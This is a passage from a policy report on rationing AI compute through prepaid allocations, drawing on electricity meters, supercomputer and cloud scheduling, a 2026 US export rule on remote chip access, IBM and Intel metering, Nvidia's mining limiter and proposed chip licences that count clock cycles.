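An issuer of compute could copy both ideas. A developer might have a small reserve to use if an instalment arrives late, and the issuer would deduct the amount used from the next one. On the example cluster of 10,000 chips, a two-day reserve would be 480,000 GPU-hours, a little over 2% of the allocation. The issuer could also let credit run out only when its staff are available to correct a mistake.

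### What carries over to chips

Most of the STS process would work for AI chips with few changes. The standard includes a credit type for time, measured in tenths of a minute, so a GPU-hour would be 600 units. The issuer could send a separate code to each of the 10,000 chips, and each chip would count down its own credit and stop at zero. The chips would not need a permanent connection to the issuer, which could matter to a developer that keeps its cluster off the internet for security.

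Chips could also improve on STS. They can send messages as well as receive them, so they can supply a nonce for each grant and report both registers to an auditor. They also have the computing power to check digital signatures, so they would not need to store a secret that could also be used to create credit. The issuer would still have to protect its signing key, and who should hold that key is a separate question.

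The rollover suggests that designers should use large counters and avoid a common end date. A chip that runs at 2 billion clock cycles per second would fill a 32-bit counter in about two seconds, whereas a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years. Making a counter larger costs very little before production and may be impossible afterwards. Millions of households received their key-change codes over several years, but if a whole fleet of chips rejected new credit on the same day, a developer could have to stop its research and its service to customers at once. Replacing keys would be easier than in 2024, though, because the chips are together in data centres and can receive messages over a network, without anyone typing 80 digits.

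Insider fraud would be a greater danger for compute than for electricity. A household's credit code is worth what one family spends on power, so Eskom's thieves needed a large number of codes to do serious damage. One instalment in the example covers 7.2 million GPU-hours, or $14.4 million of chip time at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The extra progress could be worth far more than that to a developer racing its competitors, so a bribe for even a single instalment might make sense.

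The comparison with prepaid electricity meters is weaker when it comes to cutting off supply. An electricity company supplies the good that the meter counts, so it can still disconnect the line in the street if a customer tampers with the switch. A developer already has its chips, and the issuer's credit only gives it permission to use them, so a developer that defeats the meter can keep running them. The issuer would need other leverage, such as control over the supply of new chips or over the data centre's power.

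Electricity is also easier to ration because the supplier doesn't need to know what it is used for. A kilowatt-hour counts the same whether it runs a refrigerator or charges a car, and the company has no reason to object to either. STS can assign different tariffs to different customers, but not to different uses within a home. An issuer that wants to limit capabilities research without interrupting a chatbot would have to tell the two apart, which a GPU-hour meter can't do. Even emergency credit would be hard to reserve for serving the developer's customers. The two-day reserve on the example cluster amounts to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, and unless the issuer could see what the chips were doing, a developer could use all of it to finish a training run.

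## Allocations on supercomputers and rented cloud chips

An allocation is much easier to enforce when the issuer owns the machine, because users can reach the chips only through the issuer's software. Supercomputer centres have rationed computer time this way for decades. Cloud companies have the same control over the AI chips they rent out, but they use it mainly to bill customers accurately.

### From an award to a balance

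The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California runs supercomputers for research funded by the US Department of Energy. Research groups apply for time once a year, and the department's programme managers decide most of the awards. Each project receives node-hours, where a node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and the project's leader can divide them among its members. On Perlmutter, NERSC's main machine in 2025, a GPU node contains four Nvidia A100 chips, so one node-hour equals four GPU-hours. NERSC can take hours back from projects that leave too many unused, which discourages hoarding.

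Users can't simply start a program on the nodes. They submit a job to a scheduler called Slurm, open-source software that many AI developers also use on their own clusters. The request gives the number of nodes and the longest time the job may take. Slurm puts the job in a queue and assigns nodes to it when enough are free. The charge is

charge = nodes × hours × priority factor

A job is charged for the hours it runs, not the hours the user requested. In NERSC's 2025 rules, the charge factor was 1 for regular jobs and at least 2 for jobs that moved ahead in the queue. A job that reserves whole nodes is charged for all four chips in each node, even if three are idle.

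### One job through the account

Slurm can store a limit on the total time each account may use. By default, it adds the latest use of all running jobs to their accounts' totals every five minutes. With the "safe" setting on, Slurm starts a job only if the account has enough time left for the whole time requested, after setting aside enough for the jobs already running. A prepaid phone network similarly sets aside credit for the next stretch of a call, but Slurm sets aside time for the whole job.

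Suppose a project has used 9,000 of its 10,000 awarded node-hours. One member submits job A, requesting 64 nodes for up to 12 hours (768 node-hours). Six hours after job A starts, a colleague submits job B, requesting 32 nodes for up to 10 hours (320 node-hours).

| Event | Spent | Set aside | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before job A | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Job A starts | 9,000 | 768 | 232 |
| Six hours later, job B has to wait | 9,384 | 384 | 232 |
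| Job A finishes early, after 9 hours | 9,576 | 0 | 424 |
| Job B starts | 9,576 | 320 | 104 |
| Job B finishes after 10 hours | 9,896 | 0 | 104 |

Job B has to wait even if half the machine is idle, because the project has only 232 node-hours free. When job A finishes early, Slurm releases the 192 node-hours the job didn't use, and job B can start.

With the setting off, Slurm starts any job while the account is below its limit, and stops the account's running jobs when it reaches that limit. If the project then used its last 104 node-hours on another 64-node job, Slurm would stop that job after about an hour and a half. By default, a program gets 30 seconds between the warning signal and the forced stop, which may be too short to save a large model's parameters.

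NERSC also lets projects that have used up their award submit jobs to an "overrun" queue. These jobs are not charged, but they have the lowest priority, and NERSC may interrupt them when charged jobs need the nodes. This makes sense for a research centre, because the nodes would otherwise sit idle. But an overrun queue would defeat the purpose of an allocation meant to limit an AI developer's total compute, because a developer with a half-empty cluster could continue almost as before.

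An issuer of compute would also have to change Slurm's default treatment of past use. To help groups share a machine fairly over time, Slurm gradually reduces each account's recorded use, with a half-life of seven days unless the administrator sets another. If a developer used 1 million GPU-hours and then paused for a week, its recorded use would fall to 500,000. Centres that grant a fixed amount of compute have to switch this decay off.

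The "safe" check would also be awkward for a long training run. The example developer, with 10,000 chips and 7.2 million GPU-hours every 30 days, could never start a 90-day job, because it would need 21.6 million GPU-hours up front. Supercomputer users already avoid this problem by splitting long computations into shorter jobs. NERSC's regular queue allowed at most 48 hours per job in 2025, so longer ones had to save their state and continue in a new job. A 48-hour job on the example cluster would use 480,000 GPU-hours. The scheduler would check the balance before each job, and when credit ran out, the developer would have a recent save and lose almost no work.

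All this relies on the centre controlling Slurm. An administrator can raise an account's limit with one command, so a developer that runs Slurm on its own cluster can give itself more hours. Meters on machines the user owns therefore need other protections.

### Quotas, prepaid blocks and spending alerts

Commercial clouds usually let customers use chips first and pay at the end of the month. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, offers several ways to limit this, but each lacks at least one part of a pre-paid allocation. The details below are as of 2025.

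A quota limits how many chips a customer can run at the same time. AWS measures quotas in virtual processors. A server with eight H100s has 192 virtual processors, so a quota of 1,920 allows ten servers, or 80 chips. New customers often start with a quota of zero for such servers and have to ask for more. Quotas protect AWS against fraud and customers against expensive mistakes, but like a limit on chip purchases, they don't cap total use over time.

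AWS also sells time on AI chips in advance, as "Capacity Blocks". The customer reserves up to 64 servers per block for between one day and about six months, starting within the next eight weeks, and pays the full price upfront. A 14-day block of 64 servers with eight H100s each contains 172,032 GPU-hours. Half an hour before the block ends, AWS starts shutting down anything still running to free the chips for the next customer.

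Capacity Blocks come closest to a pre-paid allocation with a hard cut-off, and they end at a set time, so enforcing them doesn't require metering usage. Customers lose any hours they leave idle. An issuer could ration compute in the same way, by granting a developer a certain number of chips between two dates. That would be simple to audit, but the developer would have an incentive to keep the chips busy and couldn't save hours for a larger experiment later. A block also doesn't limit a customer's total compute, because the customer can buy another block or rent more chips at the hourly price.

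For everything else, customers can set a budget. AWS alerts them when spending reaches a chosen share of it, and can also stop certain servers or block new ones if the customer sets that up. But AWS updates the billing data behind these budgets at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. In 12 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips can use 120,000 GPU-hours, which cost $240,000 at $2 per hour. In the five minutes between Slurm's updates, the same cluster uses about 830 GPU-hours. An issuer would not have to accept the delay in AWS's billing process, since the cloud company knows at once when a server starts or stops and could calculate a running total from that.

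Hard spending limits are mostly for small accounts. Microsoft's Azure disables the services of customers on free credit when the credit runs out, but doesn't offer this limit on ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts. An unexpected shutdown would interrupt the customer's business and cost Microsoft revenue. Large AI developers' contracts with cloud companies tend to commit the developer to a minimum purchase rather than a maximum.

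### What providers can count without reading data

To bill customers, a cloud company must know which chips each one used and for how long. According to Ansari, providers already collect other information too, including how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. None of this requires access to a customer's text, code or model. Ansari considers these records the most immediately available way to monitor compute.

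Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that rented chips are much easier to govern than sold ones, because a cloud company can restrict or end access at any time. A government can block the sale of a chip, but after the sale it has little influence over who uses it or how. They advised the US government to require identity checks for customers above a compute threshold, similar to banks' know-your-customer checks, rather than ban whole countries from renting.

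Their starting point was a US executive order of October 2023, which told the government to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models, initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still sees the order as evidence that such reporting is practical, although nobody has tested whether the reports would be accurate if customers tried to evade them.

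In a related proposal that Ansari describes, Egan and Heim suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. Converting chip-hours into operations is hard because the provider doesn't know the customer's utilisation. If it assumed that every H100 ran at its peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it would report 10²⁶ FLOP after 28 million GPU-hours, but a customer at 40% utilisation would need 69 million GPU-hours to reach that total. A provider that assumed high utilisation would therefore send many false warnings, while one that assumed low utilisation might miss a customer that used its chips unusually efficiently.

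An allocation in GPU-hours avoids this conversion. For the example allocation of 21.6 million GPU-hours over 90 days, a warning at 80% would come on day 72. The issuer would then have 18 days to decide whether to grant more, and the developer would have time to finish or save its work.

Customers can evade a count by dividing their work among providers. If warnings start at 50% of the threshold, a customer that uses 45% at each of three companies receives no warning, even though its total is 135% of the threshold. A single large training run is hard to divide because its chips must constantly exchange results. Separate experiments and serving customers are much easier to divide, and an allocation for a developer's total compute would have to count those too.

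Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information about customers that approach the threshold. With a technique called private set intersection, two providers can compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which names appear on both, so each would find out that a large customer also uses a lot of compute elsewhere. This works only if the names are reliable. A developer that rents through subsidiaries or resellers would appear as several customers unless the providers had checked who owned them.

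Provider records also don't cover developers that own their data centres. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings. Its internal records may be as detailed as a cloud bill, but no separate company's revenue depends on counting every hour. Heim and Egan expected high building costs to push frontier developers towards rented chips, which would help a government that relied on cloud companies. But an issuer that counted only rented chips would barely constrain a developer like Google and would give the others a reason to build their own data centres.

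### The US ceiling on rented compute

In November 2026, the US government made overseas data centres check who rents their chips. It had already required a licence to export advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that in the mid-2020s these companies still appeared able to rent such chips lawfully in other countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them. ChinaTalk estimates, using figures it calls illustrative, that chips rented abroad make up a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

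*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. The Bureau administers export controls for the US Commerce Department. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such a company after receiving the chips.

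"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI corrects for number formats in the same way. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the ceiling is roughly 760 H100s, as ChinaTalk reports, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

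The ceiling is more like a cloud quota than an allocation, because it does not count cumulative hours of use. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s running all year would perform 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold in the EU AI Act. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the reported training compute of current frontier models, would take about a century. The ceiling would therefore prevent frontier training at a single site, and ChinaTalk notes that it also covers large deployments of finished models.

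Private companies do most of the checking. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted companies, keep records of the answers and warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises that the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide enough information. Renting through an intermediary or paying someone else to do the training doesn't avoid the rule. A licence is also required when the chips train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres may therefore need to know who their customers' customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud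 Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the ceiling have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't provide for shutting off the chips they already have, and the US government has no switch to do so. Its leverage is over future shipments, which matter much more to a data centre that wants to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

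The Bureau will decide on applications case by case. It also requires licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, who received it and its TPP. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set quotas on chip exports to many countries but which the government never enforced.

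### Gaps and enforcement

A Chinese company could still rent chips inside the United States, because the licence requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point.

Companies may also be able to stay under the ceiling by splitting their rentals. The ceiling applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Under that definition, a company could apparently rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, for a total of 15,000. These would be poorly suited to training one large model but adequate for running experiments or serving customers. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method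 of adding up sites important subjects for public comments, which the Bureau accepts until 19 January 2027.

The exemption for recommender systems could be even larger. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose which products or videos to show, and the Bureau doesn't consider the systems the same threat to national security. A company may rent any number of chips without a licence if it uses them only for this purpose and the required filing has been made. ChinaTalk reports that 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs two large data centres in Malaysia, comes from a single technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exemption allows companies to use chips to rank videos, but the same chips could train a language model. The Bureau would have to verify how the chips are used, which it can't tell from a customer's identity or chip-hours.

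Some companies will also try to hide who the customer is. ChinaTalk points to Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the US. The rule's effect depends heavily on how much of the rented compute it stops. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points stopped delays the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month as of the end of 2028, and stopping half would delay it by somewhat more than five months.

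Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security will enforce the rule firmly is uncertain. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the agency that has to enforce the rule is not the one that pushed for it. ChinaTalk adds that a week later, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during an unresolved scandal over diverted chips and espionage. The Bureau expects about a hundred more applications a year and has named no criteria for them. It has also become much slower at processing licences, so a delay could have the same effect as a refusal. When ByteDance and Alibaba earlier applied to use 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres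 in Southeast Asia, the Bureau returned all the applications without a decision.

The legal basis is open to challenge as well. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. It now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023. If a court disagreed, the government could still control where chips are shipped, but it might need a new law to limit the computing hours that a foreign data centre sells.

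## Processors whose capacity the seller meters after the sale

Supercomputer centres and cloud companies keep possession of their machines, whereas many AI developers have their own chips in buildings they control. Some computer makers have metered machines under similar conditions, where the customer has the processors but the seller controls how many run or what they can do.

### Prepaid capacity on IBM mainframes

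IBM sells mainframes, the large computers that banks use to process payments, with more processors than the customer has paid for. The extra processors are inactive until a change in IBM's low-level software switches them on. Some customers, such as a retailer in its busiest week, need them for only a few days at a time. On the z17 mainframe, temporary capacity can at most double what the customer has bought (IBM, *Capacity on Demand User's Guide*, 2025).

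IBM customers can prepay for units called "tokens", which are unrelated to the tokens in AI training. For specialised processors, such as those that run Linux, one unit pays for one processor for one day. General-purpose processors come in several speeds, so IBM instead counts their capacity, using a measure that it also uses to charge for software. The first kind of unit resembles a GPU-hour, and the second resembles an H100-equivalent hour.

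In IBM's example, a customer orders an upgrade to 32 general-purpose processors for three days and eight Linux processors for two days. The Linux part comes to 16 units. The customer doesn't have to follow this plan, and could instead use the 16 units to run four Linux processors for four days.

The machine deducts units every 24 hours, based on the highest number of processors active during that time. In an example from IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand* (2012), it deducts five units for a peak of five processors. A customer that started with 16 units and reached this peak every day would have 11 left after the first day, 6 after the second and 1 after the third, which is too few for a fourth day. According to a guide to the older z13s mainframe on ManualsLib, a manual-sharing site, the machine then deactivates everything the customer activated from the same order, even if other parts of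 the order still have credit. Warnings start five days before the units run out, so the customer has time to buy more.

After the cut-off, the machine returns to the capacity that the customer has bought permanently. Running programs generally continue, but they share fewer processors. IBM warns that this can cause performance problems if the customer hasn't first taken the extra processors out of use. The machine doesn't make the change if it would leave no shared processors for programs that need them.

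An issuer of compute could copy this floor by permanently authorising, say, 4,000 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips and letting the other 6,000 run on credit. When credit ran out, the developer could keep its chatbot online with the permanent chips. A training run on all 10,000 would probably crash, because each chip handles part of the job, but the developer could restart it more slowly on the 4,000. The issuer would therefore have to count the permanent chips' 35 million GPU-hours a year as part of the allocation. It should also avoid charging by the daily peak, because a developer that used the whole cluster for one hour would be charged for a full day's use, or 240,000 GPU-hours.

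IBM can check much of what its customers activate. A customer's mainframe regularly sends IBM data about its configuration, including whether temporary capacity is active, and IBM uses these data to bill customers who pay afterwards. Before selling a mainframe, the owner must delete its capacity orders and send IBM a final report. On the z17, a company can also require a second employee to approve each activation. This helps against an insider acting alone, but not against employees working together, as was suspected at Eskom.

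IBM also sells backup capacity, which a customer can activate for up to 90 days in an emergency or 10 days as a test. During a test, the customer may run ordinary work on the backup processors only if it shuts down at least as much capacity elsewhere. The machine counts the days, but the condition on ordinary work is a promise the customer makes in the contract. An issuer that granted emergency credit for serving customers might have to rely on a similar promise.

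### Late payment on IBM's Power servers

On older versions of its Power servers, a line of business computers, IBM counted temporary use in processor minutes. Customers paid for these in packs of 100, according to IBM's *Utility Capacity on Demand billing features*. Each server could accumulate only a limited number of minutes before the customer reported them. IBM's *Using Utility Capacity on Demand* gives a limit of 1,000 minutes for servers with up to four inactive processors, which four processors would reach in a little over four hours. A limit on unreported use would also suit AI chips that are rarely in contact with the issuer, because it restricts how much a developer can use between readings.

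The newer system lets customers combine several servers into a pool. They buy a base capacity for the pool, and IBM activates the remaining processors and meters any use above the base by the minute. IBM (2026) still offers this on its Power11 servers. Customers can buy credits in advance, and IBM's online console deducts their use from these credits every day. Since 2022, they have been able to pay at the end of the month instead, as IT Jungle's *Power Private Cloud Gets More Cloudy With Pricing Tweaks* (2022) reports.

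When a customer's balance runs out, IBM (2020) gives them 30 days to buy more credit, and then slows the servers down rather than stopping them. The same happens if the customer's account is past due. In its terms for US government customers, IBM counts processors that stay on after the agreed period as used, so an overrun leads to a larger bill.

This leniency makes sense for a seller, which loses little if the customer pays a month late. But on the example cluster, 30 days at full load would use an entire instalment. The issuer could deduct that usage from the next instalment, but the developer would already have the results.

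Metering also leads to disputes. In *LPAR IBM i debit credits rapidly from PEP 2.0 needlessly*, a June post on IBM's user forum, Sosa (2025) complained that a server was consuming credits for a program that was installed but not in use. The accepted answer was to uninstall the program and ask IBM for a refund. An issuer of compute would need a similar way to correct its meter quickly, since a wrong deduction could stop a developer's chips.

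### Intel On Demand

Intel's On Demand programme, originally called Software Defined Silicon, let customers pay to activate extra features on server chips they had already bought. Intel built the controls for this into the processor. The features included accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular tasks.

The activation relied on digital signatures. *Update ioctl-number.rst for Intel Software Defined Silicon interface* (Box, 2021), an Intel engineer's proposed change to the Linux operating system, described three steps. The customer's software first writes a key certificate to the chip's permanent memory. It then loads a licence for a feature, which the chip checks with that key before activating the feature. Finally, the software can read a certificate of the chip's configuration to see which features are active.

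A year later, *Add meter certificate support* (Box, 2022) added a way to read how much the customer had used the activated features, so that Intel could charge by consumption. Intel thus had several parts of a compute allocation in a commercial chip: a signed licence, a report on the chip's state and a meter reading. The reading supported billing, but an allocation also needs a declining balance and a cut-off, which the proposed licences for AI chips would add.

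Intel appears to have ended the programme. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the feature was available on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips but is absent from Xeon 6. Intel also closed the project's public software repository to further changes in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel doesn't seem to have announced or explained the decision.

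Intel most likely ended its pay-to-use program for lack of demand. TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative* argues that the largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for circuits they had already bought. This is the outlet's interpretation, but it is plausible. The same companies are among the main buyers of AI chips, and they would have even less reason to choose a chip with a meter that limits their total use if a competitor sold an unmetered one. A government that wanted metered AI chips would therefore probably have to require them from every seller.

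### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, Nvidia's graphics cards were popular with cryptocurrency miners, who earn digital coins by having computers perform many calculations, and gamers had trouble finding cards to buy. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia would roughly halve the speed at which its new RTX 3060 card could mine Ethereum, then the main currency mined with graphics cards, and would sell separate cards for miners. Nvidia said it wanted to leave more gaming cards for gamers, although the new product line also gave it a commercial reason to separate the two groups.

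The limiter had to slow down mining without affecting games. Nvidia therefore designed the driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, to recognise characteristics of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to define because every miner had to perform the same publicly known calculation.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, expects a licence for AI chips to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter, because the licence can count all work alike. An issuer that wanted to limit only capabilities research would lose this advantage. It would also have a harder task than Nvidia had, since training and inference share much of their arithmetic and developers constantly change their software.

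Before the launch, an Nvidia spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter, as Notebookcheck reported. The card went on sale on 25 February. By mid-March, Nvidia had admitted accidentally removing the limiter from some cards. It had published a driver that still contained internal development code, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Checking signatures doesn't prevent such mistakes, because the faulty software, like Eskom's fraudulent codes, comes from the authorised source.

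Nvidia restored the limit with a later driver, but miners partly defeated it in 2021 and apparently defeated it in full by mid-2022. A few months later, Ethereum stopped using mining. The limiter had never covered all of Nvidia's cards, because the company left those it had already sold unrestricted. Meters on new AI chips would have the same gap unless the issuer could add meters to older chips or replace those chips.

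### What the user has to lose

These cases suggest that a meter's success depends on the user's incentives as well as on its technical protections. A user who cares only about money gains from cheating if

G > p × L

where G is the value of the extra use, p the probability that the seller or issuer finds out, and L the loss to the user if it does.

Removing the limiter roughly doubled what a miner could earn from a card, and Nvidia's own mining cards were a poor substitute. Figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* show that an unrestricted RTX 3070 gaming card mined about twice as much per unit of electricity as the fastest mining card. Miners risked very little by removing the limiter, because someone who bought a card in a shop had no continuing contract with Nvidia and owed it no usage reports.

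IBM's customers are in almost the opposite position. Cheating would save them the fee for some extra capacity, but it would break signed agreements with a company that supports their most important computers and receives regular data from them. They can also easily get more capacity legally by buying more units. Some even want the meter to limit them, and IBM explains in an older manual that the units are meant to help customers control hardware costs.

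AI developers resemble IBM's customers in what they could lose. The largest are well-known companies with enormous data centres, and most need a steady supply of new chips. They have many employees who might report a violation. Their motive to evade a limit is closer to that of the miners, and probably stronger, because miners could buy slower or less efficient cards, whereas a developer that had used up its allocation could not lawfully buy more compute at any price.

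Suppose a developer could cheat on its metering to gain one instalment, worth $14.4 million at the price assumed earlier, with a 10% chance of discovery. A penalty of more than $144 million would make cheating unprofitable on average, and losing access to new chips could easily cost a large developer that much. But if the developer believed that the extra compute would put it ahead of a competitor and valued this lead at $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it.

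Developers would also be better than most miners at getting around a limiter, since they employ engineers who program AI chips at a low level. But a developer that found a way around it would have good reason to keep the method from competitors, while a miner could publish it for everyone. A developer's method would therefore spread less widely, but the issuer might take longer to discover it.

The seller's incentives differ too. IBM earns more when its meter records all use, so it has a reason to maintain the meter. Nvidia received no payment for the mining that its limiter prevented. A maker of AI chips might sell fewer chips if allocations reduced demand, and this conflict of interest affects whether it should run the meter. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so it would be both seller and customer. An issuer would need another way to put pressure on such a developer, for example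 through influence over the factories that make the chips.

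## Licences that let an AI chip run for a fixed number of cycles

No AI chip on the market appears to stop when its owner's prepaid allocation runs out, but researchers have described how one could. In January 2024, CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues called a similar idea "offline licensing" in a report published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In April 2024, Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, which a chipmaker might add to existing chips through a firmware update.

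Petrie wanted these licences to support US export controls. A stolen or smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out, and whoever held it would not be issued another. An issuer could use the same mechanism for a pre-paid allocation, but the exact count matters more there because the licence also limits how much compute the developer can use.

### From start-up to the halt at zero

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file for one chip.

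| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | Prevents other chips from using the licence |
| Licence number | Lets the chip reject a licence it has already used |
| Allowed clock cycles | Gives the amount of credit |
| Signature | Shows that the issuer wrote the licence and nobody has changed it |

When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory and makes four checks. The identity in the licence must match the chip's own, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used. The amount must be reasonable, for example not negative. Finally, the signature must match the issuer's public key. This key is part of the firmware, so a developer can't substitute its own without invalidating the chipmaker's signature on the firmware.

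If no licence passes verification, the chip reports an error, requests a new licence and does no computation. If one passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowed cycles to the meter and works normally. The firmware deducts cycles as the clock ticks. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence. Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip so that it can continue without interruption. This would matter in training because one chip waiting for a licence can hold up thousands of others that need its results.

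Unlike an STS meter, the chip doesn't accept credit out of order. Once it has used licence 7, it will never accept licence 6, so a developer that loaded licence 7 first would lose the credit from licence 6.

### One licence on the example cluster

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second) uses them up in about 588,000 seconds, which is 6.8 days or 163 GPU-hours.

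In the example of 10,000 chips and 21.6 million GPU-hours, each chip's share is 2,160 hours, or 1.32 × 10¹⁶ cycles. For each chip, the issuer would have to write 13 full licences and one small one, which makes 140,000 files in total. Software could request and load them, so the number of files shouldn't be a problem in itself.

Dividing credit among chips is more awkward, because a developer couldn't move it from idle chips to busy ones, and a broken chip's unused licences would be unusable. The issuer could replace those licences, but it would want evidence that the chip was broken, because otherwise the developer could use both the old licences and the replacements.

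The issuer also has to decide how much credit to send at a time. If it sends one licence per chip each week, it can stop the cluster within about a week by sending no more. If the developer already has licences for all 90 days, the issuer can't cancel them remotely, because the chips don't need to contact the issuer before using them.

### Why the design counts cycles

Petrie gives several reasons for counting cycles instead of operations. Cycles are close to a plain measure of chip time, which makes rules simple to write, and all AI chips can count them. A chip probably has more than one clock, so its firmware could compare the clocks to detect tampering. Petrie also wanted only to switch chips on or off, not to control in detail what they did.

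Petrie's meter would count cycles, so it couldn't distinguish training from inference any better than one that counts GPU-hours. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites Petrie's paper and describes offline licensing as a quota in FLOP, but his meter would not measure FLOP. A single licence of his would cover 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP on an H100 at 30% utilisation and 2.9 × 10²⁰ at 50%.

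*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a list, adapted from the RAND report, of other quantities a chip could count.

| Quantity | Work it reflects |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point circuits | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer circuits | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling parameters, intermediate results and batches of data |
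| Data moved between AI chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data moved between an AI chip and the rest of the server | Saving a model, distributed training, loading data |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is used |

None of these quantities separates training from inference on its own. Large models often need several chips even to answer a question, so heavy traffic between chips could mean either. A combination might work better, since constant traffic among thousands of chips together with regular saving of the model would suggest training. Counting several quantities would also make false readings easier to notice. But a developer could try to disguise its training by changing when the chips exchange data. The issuer would also need a rule for cases where the counts disagreed.

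### Reused licences and copied identities

To reject old licences, the chip has to record the highest licence number it has used, in memory that the developer can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory isn't enough, because even if the chip signed the record, a developer could save an old copy with its valid signature and restore it later.

Petrie's preferred solution is eFuses, tiny fuses inside a chip that firmware can permanently burn. Each new licence would burn one more fuse. Chips can use the same method to record the oldest firmware version they may run. But Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses, which would limit how many licences it could accept in its lifetime.

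If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with fewer spare fuses needs larger licences. A chip that runs continuously for three years and has 100 spare fuses needs licences that last at least 11 days each. With 20 fuses, each licence must last at least 55 days, so an issuer that wanted to stop the chip might have to wait almost two months.

A chip without suitable memory could instead request permission with a new nonce every time it starts. It would need no permanent record, but the developer couldn't restart any chip without a reply from the issuer. If the developer keeps a cluster off the internet, somebody would have to carry the messages in and out.

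A developer might also copy one chip's identity to the others. If all 10,000 chips had the same identity, a single licence per week could run the whole cluster. Each chip therefore needs an identity that is very difficult to change. If the manufacturer hasn't given it one, the chip could generate a random identity and store it in protected memory. The developer must still be able to read this identity to request a licence.

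### False readings and old firmware

A developer could make some cycles go uncounted by tampering with the wires that carry the meter's signals. Petrie considers this hard to prevent in general. He suggests comparing several readings and penalising any mismatch, for example by cancelling the remaining credit.

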